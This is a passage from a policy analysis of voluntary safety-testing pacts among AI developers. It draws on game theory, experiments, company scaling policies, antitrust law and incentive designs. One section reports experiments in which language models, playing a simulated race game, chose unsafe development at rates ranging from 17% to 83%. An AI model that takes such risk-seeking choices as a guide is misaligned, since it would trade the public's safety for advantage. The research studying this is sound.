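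Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators in the company, such as those from METR, which assesses frontier models. These evaluators would help a pledge even if they could not impose sanctions, because rivals would see a breach sooner.

### Promises to avoid a catastrophe

A pledge may need no threat if everyone knows exactly how much effort would prevent a disaster. Suppose six developers would each lose 36 in a disaster that happens unless their total testing reaches 24, and testing has no other benefit. If each promises to test at level 4, at a cost of 8, any developer that did nothing would save 8 but lose 36, so they all keep their promises.

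Now suppose the six developers know only that the total testing required to prevent a disaster is between 12 and 36, with every value equally likely. Within that range, another unit of testing lowers the chance of disaster by 1/24, which is worth 1.5 to each developer. No developer would therefore test above level 1.5, so the total would be at most 9. Because this is below the minimum of 12, no developer has a reason to test at all. Yet each would be better off if all six tested at level 6, which would cost each of them 18 and rule out the loss of 36.

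Barrett and Dannenberg tested this contrast in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In such experiments, players invest money from a personal fund to keep their group from crossing a threshold that would impose heavy losses on everyone. Fear of crossing a known threshold made success almost certain, even when players did not know how large the losses would be. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

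Uncertainty about the threshold also changed the pledges. When the threshold was known, groups proposed a safe target, pledged their shares and contributed what they had pledged. EfD Initiative's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* extends this result to the probable behavior of countries. When the threshold was uncertain, players pledged less than their group's proposals called for, then contributed less than they had pledged.

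Cooperation can succeed even when some uncertainty about the threshold remains. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that it would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above, and behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that level. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players who know of an uncertain threshold also cooperate more than players who face no threshold.

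Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be to become catastrophically dangerous, or how much testing would be enough, so developers are closer to the uncertain case. Tests that locate a dangerous capability more precisely might make pledges easier to keep, as well as making models safer. This is an inference from climate change experiments whose players were not companies competing for customers.

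Reviewing pledges in public seems to help only a little. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, studied the process that the Paris Agreement uses to compare countries' promises and contributions. A review was more likely to change players' targets and pledges than their contributions, and any increase in average contributions was small. But in a later experiment, based on a bargaining model by the economist Harstad, pledge-and-review raised efficiency in every setting, perhaps because it let cooperative players find out safely whether their partners were cooperative too. The design of the review process may therefore matter as much as having one.

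*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models cooperation with non-binding AI ethics guidelines. A simulated population of 100 researchers works in groups, and those who follow the guidelines give up a share c of what they have. If the number who follow them falls below a threshold, everyone in the group loses a share m with probability r. A researcher whose choice decides the outcome gains by cooperating if r × m is larger than c. Cooperation is most successful in small groups, when c is small and people think failure is likely to hurt them. This favours a pledge among a few frontier developers over one for the whole field. But the model assumes that everyone who promises to cooperate does so, and whether developers would keep a non-binding pledge is the main uncertainty.

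### How people and language models behave in a race

A grim trigger works only if developers respond to one another's breaches. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence that people do, although players in its race game could not make promises. The analysis covers 338 people recruited online. Each pair played at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. Winners who had chosen it less often faced proportionally less risk.

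People chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The experimenters had expected less unsafe behaviour at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's choice in the previous round. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Such copying can support a pledge by discouraging players from breaking it, but if one does, the other is more likely to follow.

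The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the statistical analysis, being ahead was associated with safer choices, but the association was barely significant. In a simpler version, the estimate had the opposite sign. The experimenters looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

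Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race with language models making the decisions. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The AI models also differed in how much they responded to their opponents. In a statistical model of the choices, the opponent's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. A pledge that depends on retaliation would be hard to sustain among players that ignore what others do.

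Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, which is closer to the situation real developers face. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so the races do not isolate the effect of group size.

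These results are poor evidence about companies. Describing a model's character as more or less willing to take risks changed its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time. Neither experiment tests how players behave when one developer's accident harms them all.

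### Company policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have written conditional commitments into their safety frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, contains three. The first two concern "highly capable" models, such as ones that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
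- **Competitors are careful.** This is the promise, mentioned earlier, to match competitors' safety measures if all of them have made a strong case for safety.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. In their example, the leader benefits from pausing only if the rival also paces after catching up. Anthropic's second commitment covers that stage, but only if every relevant competitor is careful. OpenAI's option to relax its own requirements applies when a rival is careless.

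In the running example, making the pledge conditional on everyone taking part could bring in the sixth developer if it believed that the other five would really stop cooperating without it. If it stayed out anyway and the five did stop, the total for all six would fall from 93 to 33. The condition therefore makes the pledge more attractive to join, but also makes it easier for one careless developer to destroy.

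Anthropic gives a different reason for its conditions. Its earlier policy committed it to adequate safeguards whatever other developers did, but it now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

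Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that only statements of intent remain, and regrets the loss of promises that Anthropic had treated as damaging to break. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, replies that the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not adhere to similar commitments. If so, the promise was conditional from the start, and the new version mainly makes the conditions explicit.

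GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow, but warns that other developers may use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would be the same kind of copying as in the race experiment, but of written policies instead of moves in a game.

Conditional commitments also require good information about rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often be unable to tell whether the conditions apply and will have to use its judgement. A developer that wanted to avoid a delay could therefore claim that the evidence about its competitors was too weak. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on its models and aims to have outside experts review them. If every developer did the same, each could more easily tell whether the others were keeping their promises, although GovAI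 notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

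## Judging whether the predicted pact is efficient

Whether a predicted pact is efficient depends on whose payoffs count. The simplest case counts only the six developers in the running example.

### Counting only the developers

At most three developers sign if membership is open, and five sign if they bargain over membership. Together, the six developers can gain at most 75 compared with having no pact.

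| Outcome | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all six | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | – | 5.5 | 33 | 0% |
| Three sign | 7.5 | 11.5 | 57 | 32% |
| Five sign | 13.5 | 25.5 | 93 | 80% |
| Full pact | 18 | – | 108 | 100% |

A developer that tests at level z adds 6z − z²/2 to the total. This is largest at z = 6, and testing at any other level lowers the total by (6 − z)²/2. In the pact of five, each signatory tests at 5, which lowers the total by only 0.5, and the outsider tests at 1, which lowers it by 12.5. With three signatories, each tests at 3, which lowers the total by 4.5, and each of the three outsiders lowers it by 12.5.

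The pact of five is unfair because the outsider gets almost twice as much as a signatory and does a fifth of the testing. But it still achieves most of the gain, and every signatory gets far more than the 5.5 it would get without a pact.

The rules of joining matter more here than whether everyone signs, because going from three members to five adds 36 to the total, while adding the sixth adds only 15. A pact with more signatures is also not always better, since a weakly enforced pact of all six can yield less in total than a fully enforced pact of five.

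The full pact has a larger total payoff, but the outsider loses 7.5 by joining the other five, so the pact is better for everyone only if the winners compensate the outsider. Heitzig describes a similar conflict in carbon markets, where a large seller of permits may prefer a smaller market that excludes a competitor, although a global market has the highest total payoff. If developers cannot pay one another, an analyst who calls the full pact better is judging that five developers' gains outweigh one developer's loss.

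### Counting the public

Suppose each unit of testing also brings the public a benefit of 4, because accidents harm people outside the industry. A unit is then worth 10 in total, 6 to the developers and 4 to the public, so the best level is 10 per developer. The members of a full pact choose 6 each because they count only their own benefits.

| Outcome | Total testing | Developers' total | Public's benefit | Combined total | Share of the possible gain |
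|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 6 | 33 | 24 | 57 | 0% |
| Three sign | 12 | 57 | 48 | 105 | 20% |
| Five sign | 26 | 93 | 104 | 197 | 58% |
| Full pact | 36 | 108 | 144 | 252 | 80% |
| All six test at level 10 | 60 | 60 | 240 | 300 | 100% |

A full pact is therefore efficient for the developers but too weak once the public is counted too. Raising the level from 6 to 10 would raise the public's payoff by 96 and lower the developers' total payoff by 48. Each developer would get 10, which is more than without a pact but less than the 18 it gets at level 6. Developers that support a pact may therefore sincerely oppose a stricter law.

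The public could also lose from testing, for instance if customers have to wait months for a useful model. If the public loses more than 2.5 per unit of testing, after subtracting any safety benefit, a full pact is worse than none. The cutoff is 3 for the pact of five and 4 for the pact of three. At a loss of 3.5 per unit, the combined payoff to developers and the public is 12 without a pact, 15 with three signatories, 2 with five and −18 with six. The developers' own payoffs don't depend on the public's loss, so their support for the full pact does not show whether it is efficient.

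### How a pact could do more harm than good

The most direct danger is that a pact works like a cartel. Developers could use safety talks to agree on release dates or prices, and each would earn more because customers would have fewer alternatives. The developers' combined earnings would rise even if the tests prevented no accidents.

A pact can also raise the costs of new competitors. Suppose its audits cost each company $50 million a year. A developer with annual revenue of $5 billion would spend 1% of it on audits, while one with $100 million would spend half. If the standard becomes law, or large customers insist on it, the smaller company may have to close. Customers would then have one fewer supplier to choose from, and the six incumbents would face less competition.

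If a pact leaves out a careless developer, some customers may switch to that developer. Suppose five careful developers serve 90% of customers, with an expected harm of 1 per customer, and a careless one serves the other 10%, with an expected harm of 4. The average harm is 1.3. A pact among the five halves the harm from their models but delays their releases. If 20% of all customers then switch to the careless developer, the average harm rises to 1.55. The pact reduces harm only if fewer than about 13% switch. If the outsider were as careful as the other five were before the pact, switching could reduce the benefit but not reverse it.

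A pact with a weak standard could lead developers to test less. Some developers test partly to satisfy customers and regulators, who might accept a pact's certificate instead of examining each developer's tests. If the certificate required only level 0.5, and all six developers responded by cutting their testing from 1 to 0.5, their total payoff would fall from 33 to 17.25. The public would also lose if it benefits from testing.

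### When a weak safety rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show another way a safety rule can reduce safety. Their model has a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a field such as medicine. A regulator first sets minimum safety levels, with strict penalties for missing them. The generalist then invests in performance and safety, the specialist adds to either, and the two share the revenue.

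A version of the model with only safety shows how the rule backfires. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns two companies 4, split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist gets | Specialist gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
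| 1.6 for the specialist's finished product | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.6 for the generalist's model | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.64 | 4.2 |
| 2 for the generalist's model, 4 for the finished product | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, the generalist knows that the specialist has to reach 1.6 to sell anything, so it leaves all the safety work to the specialist, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.6. In this version, a minimum below 1.5 would change nothing, because the generalist would earn more by adding its usual 1 unit.

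A minimum safety requirement can backfire only if it is set at or below the safety level that the companies would reach without regulation. It can backfire when it covers the specialist alone or both companies, but not when it covers only the generalist. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement backfires whenever costs are quadratic, the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, and investing in one doesn't raise the cost of the other beyond a certain limit.

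If the rules for both companies are strong enough, both can end up better off, as in the last row. Each can then invest more without worrying that the other will take advantage of it, much as developers can under a binding pact.

The model was designed for AI, but it concerns a developer and its business customer, not rival developers. A pact might backfire in this way if it tested only finished products and developers could leave the safety work to the companies that adapt their models, but it would not if it set a minimum for the developers' own AI models.

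### What US law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. This test concerns competition, not whether a pact gives the largest total payoff. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat price fixing and similar agreements as illegal per se, without weighing their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

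Safety may not count as such a benefit. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one contributor says this decision arguably stops courts from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition. So a pact could be efficient for developers and the public together but still be unlawful.

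Joint testing carries less antitrust risk than an agreed halt. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law exempts the sharing of cybersecurity threat information from antitrust law, though it may not cover AI safety research more broadly.

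An agreement to pause development could count as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if a court considers such a pact a "naked" restraint, one whose only purpose is to restrict production, a safety justification is unlikely to make it lawful. Competitors that jointly fund safety research but set their own development timelines are in a much better legal position. Signatories to a pact could similarly share tests and each decide what to do with the results, but a signatory could then release a model that had failed.

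Companies also lack up-to-date official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies were still working on replacements in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it gives its view of a specific proposal. Most contributors to the Chamber's survey opposed a special exemption for AI, but many wanted this kind of guidance.

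Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, although courts may find it persuasive (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They object to the companies arranging a slowdown among themselves, but do not deny that safety requires one (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

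### Whether joint rules protect the public or incumbents

The lawsuit followed Amodei's call for a slowdown, in which he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The case for a waiver is that legal uncertainty can deter useful cooperation even if courts would eventually allow it. Felstead suggests such uncertainty may be why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's publicly released models in their 2025 exercise.

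OpenAI sees less need for a waiver. Altman said the company did not have to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said it had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and compared this to cooperation between airlines, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

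Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, suspects that the companies want protection from competition. In The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He called this his personal opinion, but it fits his earlier statements. In a speech (FTC, 2025), he favored targeted enforcement after harm occurs over regulation in advance. In August 2026, he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026).

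The Justice Department has been more open to discussion. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would continue to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September, his successor, Stanley Woodward, said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer but said none had asked. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

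Some critics focus on who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies doing so "behind an antitrust waiver". AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. It also argues that if Congress turned the White House Accord into law, the signatories would already have the required safety teams and auditors, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to pay for them.

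This criticism applies to some proposals more than others. Anthropic's draft federal bill is based on a framework that covers developers only if they build very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Small entrants would therefore avoid the cost, though a growing company would face it once it crossed either threshold. A private agreement on release dates has no such safeguard, and it would restrict competition among the largest developers even if it cost entrants nothing.

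Some opponents of an antitrust exemption still accept cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, says that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but still propose a way to structure safety talks. The main disagreement is about agreements to limit development, which could greatly benefit the public and also greatly harm competition. Showing that incumbents would profit does not settle this disagreement, because a rule can both protect incumbents and prevent accidents.

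### A checklist for claims that a pact is efficient

1. **Whose payoffs does the claim count?** A total for the signatories leaves out customers, possible accident victims, outside developers and companies that have not yet entered the market.
2. **What would happen without the pact?** The right comparison is with the testing that developers would do anyway, including any that the law requires.
3. **How much would testing change?** Compare each developer's current tests with the required ones.
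4. **Do the required tests reduce risk?** Check whether developers would drop better tests of their own, or leave safety work to their business customers.
5. **Where would customers go?** Estimate how many would switch to outsiders, and how safe the outsiders' models are.
6. **What else does the pact restrict?** Terms on prices, or on release dates unrelated to test results, need their own justification.
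7. **Could a new company afford to comply?** Compare the fixed cost with a small developer's revenue, and find out whether outsiders had a say in the standard.
8. **How wrong could the estimates be?** Calculate the loss to the public at which the pact would become worse than none. If that loss is plausible, the evidence does not support the claim.

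## Choosing terms that bring more developers in

In the running example, five developers sign and the sixth gains 7.5 by staying out. Side payments can sometimes persuade a holdout or a developer with a low stake to sign. A pact's designers can also use other terms to change what a developer gets by signing, what it gets by refusing, or what it expects the others to do.

### Minimum participation

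A minimum participation clause makes a pact void unless a set number of developers sign. If the minimum is six and nothing can replace the pact, each developer signs because its payoff is 18 with the pact and 5.5 without it. Almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015).

The clause fails if the developers can start again without the holdout. If the six-member pact became void, the other five would each get 13.5 by signing a new one and 5.5 by giving up. A developer that foresees this expects 25.5 from holding out, so it refuses to sign. The five could promise never to sign a smaller pact, but they would all want to cancel that promise once a developer refused to sign. The clause is more credible if somebody else controls whether they can sign a new pact, such as a regulator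 that will approve only a pact of all six.

The minimum need not be six. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice let countries choose the minimum before deciding whether to sign, and find that they settle on one that leaves some countries out. In the running example, developers that didn't know which of them would be left out would prefer six, because a minimum of five gives them only 15.5 on average, but a developer confident of being the one left out would argue for five.

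A minimum of six also lets a single developer block the pact. One developer might refuse whatever the terms, perhaps because its owner distrusts its rivals. With a minimum of six, the developers' total is 108 if everyone signs and 33 if one refuses. With a minimum of five, it is 93 in both cases. The higher minimum gives the larger expected total only if the chance of such a refusal is below 20%.

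### Whether people reject a smaller group

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested whether people would turn down a profitable agreement because it left somebody out. Each member of a group of four received 20 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each point in the pot gave each member 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other.

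Before contributing, each person said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. Those who were willing learned how many others were, then voted on whether to form it. It formed only if they all approved. Members split its cost of 2 points, and non-members could contribute as little as they liked. In each version, 44 people played 20 rounds, each staying in the same group throughout.

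The table shows what each member would earn if outsiders contributed nothing. Without an organisation or any contributions, everyone would keep 20 points.

| People willing to join | Member earns, 0.4 version | How often they approved it | Member earns, 0.65 version | How often they approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 3% | 25 | 38% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 23% | 38.3 | 37% |
| 4 | 31.5 | 69% | 51.5 | 91% |

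If people cared only about their own points, they would approve any organisation that gave them more than 20 points. The theory's preferred prediction was an organisation of three people in the first version and two in the second. But 83% of the organisations that formed in the first version, and 68% in the second, included all four people. When only three were willing to join, they usually rejected the organisation, even in the second version, where it would have nearly doubled their earnings.

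Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this mainly to a dislike of unfairness. Players also had 20 rounds together, so they may have refused in order to teach the fourth person to join. Both motives make a minimum participation clause more credible than the theory suggests. Five developers might refuse to go ahead if a sixth could stay out and earn almost twice as much as they would. But their executives would have to explain to investors why they had accepted a payoff of 5.5 when they could have had 13.5.

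The refusals also had a downside, because groups that started to form an organisation completed one only 43% of the time in the first version and 61% in the second. Even so, groups that could form organisations achieved 51% of the possible gain in the first version, compared with 25% for groups that could not. In the second version, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference that could be due to chance.

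### Benefits reserved for members

A pact can also offer its members a benefit that outsiders cannot get. To keep a single developer from leaving a full pact, this benefit has to be worth 7.5, or 12.5 if the other five would keep testing at level 6 after that developer left.

Sharing test results only among members can attract more developers because the benefit of joining grows with membership. If each member's results were worth 1.5 to every other member, each developer in a full pact would gain 7.5 from the other five. But members would have a reason to break the rule against sharing with outsiders. If they found a dangerous flaw that an outsider's model might also have, withholding that result would leave them exposed to any accident it caused.

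Computing power is easier to withhold, but a developer with plenty of its own would not sign to get it. Government contracts can attract only companies that want the government's business, and they work only if the government is willing to turn away an outsider with a better product. In either case, the benefit has to exceed what members pay for it, so a shared computing centre that is worth 7.5 to each member and costs each 7.5 gives them no reason to stay.

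The best-known model of this approach is *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), which proposes that countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the agreement. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions of the world under four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

At a carbon dioxide price of $25 per ton, a 3% tariff achieved all the gains from cooperation. In one example where the other high-income countries have already joined, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion a year with a 4% tariff.

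Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion a year that the United States would gain from tariffs on countries still outside. Once everyone has joined, this gain disappears, and the only incentive left is to avoid paying the tariff. Nordhaus estimates that, with a 2% tariff, being the only region outside would cost the United States $10 billion a year.

The tariff works partly because countries benefit from imposing it, whereas a grim trigger also harms those who carry it out. The AI equivalent might be a government levy on sales by developers that have not signed.

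The club failed at a carbon price of $100, where most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining unless the tariff was close to 10%. A higher target makes membership much more expensive without a similar increase in the penalty for staying out. A testing pact has the same difficulty, because a benefit large enough for a modest pact may be much too small for a strict one. If the other five developers would keep to the agreed level whatever one developer did, a benefit of 2 would hold all six at level 3. Holding them at level 10, the best level in the earlier example that counted the public, would take a benefit of 40.5.

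Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and wants to amend trade law to forbid retaliation. An AI company outside a pact might retaliate by refusing to sell chips or cloud services to the pact's members. Nordhaus warns that linking climate policy to trade could endanger the trading system. Similarly, a rule meant to penalise careless AI developers could also keep out new developers.

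### Deposits that a developer loses if it breaks the pact

If each signatory pays a deposit to an independent body when it signs, nobody has to collect the penalty later. As calculated earlier, a full pact with a 50% chance of detecting a breach needs a deposit of 25.

A deposit makes signing more expensive, even for a developer that intends to comply. If the developer could earn 10% a year on the money elsewhere, a deposit of 25 that paid no interest would cost it 2.5 a year. Its payoff from a full pact would fall from 18 to 15.5, and its gain from staying out of a pact of five would rise from 7.5 to as much as 10. Paying interest on the deposit avoids most of this cost, but a small company may still be unable to raise the money.

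The pact could also keep the deposit of a developer that withdraws, but the deposit would have to cover the 7.5 a year that the developer gains by leaving. If the developer values each year's payoff at 90% of the previous year's, those gains are worth 75 in total. That is more than four years' payoff from the full pact, and few companies would hand over so much at the start.

A deposit also gives an outsider no reason to sign. Asking all six developers for deposits before the talks begin would not solve this, because a developer that plans to hold out would not pay.

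### Sharing the winner's profits

A developer that expects an enormous prize for being first has a strong reason to avoid delay. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to give a share of extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race in which teams cut safety to get ahead. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.

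As before, a firm values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. Suppose it values a rival's safe win at 0.5, and firms' capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the lead a firm gives up for complete safety. Firms decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead, then learn everyone's capabilities and race.

If the winner has promised to give everything away, there is no advantage in winning, so every firm chooses complete safety. Each then gets whatever value it places on the donation. It signs if that is more than it would expect from the race without a clause. Applying the paper's formulas to two firms and to six gives:

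| Firms in the race | Chance of disaster without a clause | Expected payoff without a clause | A firm signs if it values a donated dollar at more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.58 | 58 cents |
| 6 | 50% | 0.29 | 29 cents |

Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. They may also sign readily if they think huge profits are unlikely, because they then expect the promise to cost them little.

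A company that places no value on donations would refuse every version of the clause. Even a smaller pledge would reduce the value of winning and the value of a rival's safe win in the same proportion, so the company would take as many risks as before and earn less. Designers could make companies more likely to sign by letting them help choose the causes.

Firms may also negotiate after they know who is ahead. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 without a clause and values a donated dollar at 60 cents. A pledge of about 53% is then enough to make it choose complete safety, and its payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.79. Such a pledge always exists if firms value a donated dollar at 50 cents or more and the race is not already safe. If the leader is so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway, it would only lose money by accepting the clause, so it refuses.

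The conditions for joining compare everyone signing with nobody signing, and leave out the possibility that five firms would go ahead without the sixth. The clause therefore relies on the same threat as a minimum participation rule. The promise may also be hard to enforce, because a company with such profits might be able to obstruct the courts.

### Required insurance

A government could require every developer to insure against accidents, so none could stay out. Insurers might then demand the testing that a pact would have required. They can charge careless companies more, inspect them or refuse to cover them.

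The danger is moral hazard: people take less care when somebody else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. In the running example, suppose insurance covers all the losses that testing prevents. If the premium is fixed, a developer saves nothing by testing, so its testing drops from level 1 to level 0. If the premium falls by some amount for each unit of testing, the developer's testing level equals that amount.

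An insurer that covers only one developer saves 1 for each unit of testing that developer does. It can therefore cut the premium by 1 per unit, which brings testing back to level 1, the same as without insurance. An insurer that covers all six developers saves 6 per unit, because each developer's testing also protects the others. If it cuts the premium by 6 per unit, every developer tests at level 6 and gets the same payoff of 18 as in a full pact.

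This supports the paper's recommendation that a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), cover the major developers. It also recommends limiting the insurance requirement to catastrophic risks and excluding pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. In the example, a captive has no reason to reward testing that protects other developers.

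The insurer has to measure testing well. If it could verify only a tenth of each developer's work, and cut premiums by 0.6 per unit instead of 6, developers would test less than they do without insurance. Critics of this approach also point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged them to hide information. A catastrophe could cost more than a mutual could pay, and there is little accident history to set its prices from. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

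### A matchmaker that charges a fee

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes an organisation that would arrange deals between AI companies, such as agreements to share computing power or data. The organisation would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. Companies would join voluntarily because finding a suitable partner, agreeing on terms and checking compliance are expensive without help.

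Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a pair of companies, but arranging it themselves would cost 12, so they do not cooperate. If a matchmaker arranges it for a fee of 4, they share a gain of 6. In general, the companies gain from using the matchmaker only if its fee is less than both the value of the deal and the cost of arranging it directly.

Once two companies have met, they might make their next deal without the matchmaker, and each would save 2, its half of the fee. To prevent this, the matchmaker would exclude companies that bypass it. If companies make one deal a year and value each year's gains at 0.9 times the previous year's, an excluded company would lose 27 in future gains. Bypassing the matchmaker would therefore leave a company worse off if the matchmaker was sure to find out.

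The deals also make AI advance faster, which increases the risk, so the fee is supposed to equal the expected harm from the extra speed. The paper assumes that fees will be small compared with the value of deals. The scheme could fail if they aren't, and even a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe could cause more expected harm than a deal is worth. If the harm were 15 in the example, the correct fee would rightly stop the deal, but it would leave the matchmaker with no income.

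The research that the fees pay for could also make AI more capable. The paper shows that if too much of it does, arranging more deals cannot make up for this. The matchmaker would then have to screen projects.

The scheme does not commit anyone to testing, but a testing pact could offer it as a benefit by opening the matchmaker only to signatories. In the example, this would be worth 3 a year to each company, less than half of what a full pact would require.

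### How long the pact lasts

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, find that the choice of an agreement's length can attract members, though a longer pact would seem harder to join because it commits a developer for more years. In their model, countries pollute and invest in clean technology. A complete contract covers both pollution and investment, while an incomplete one covers only pollution.

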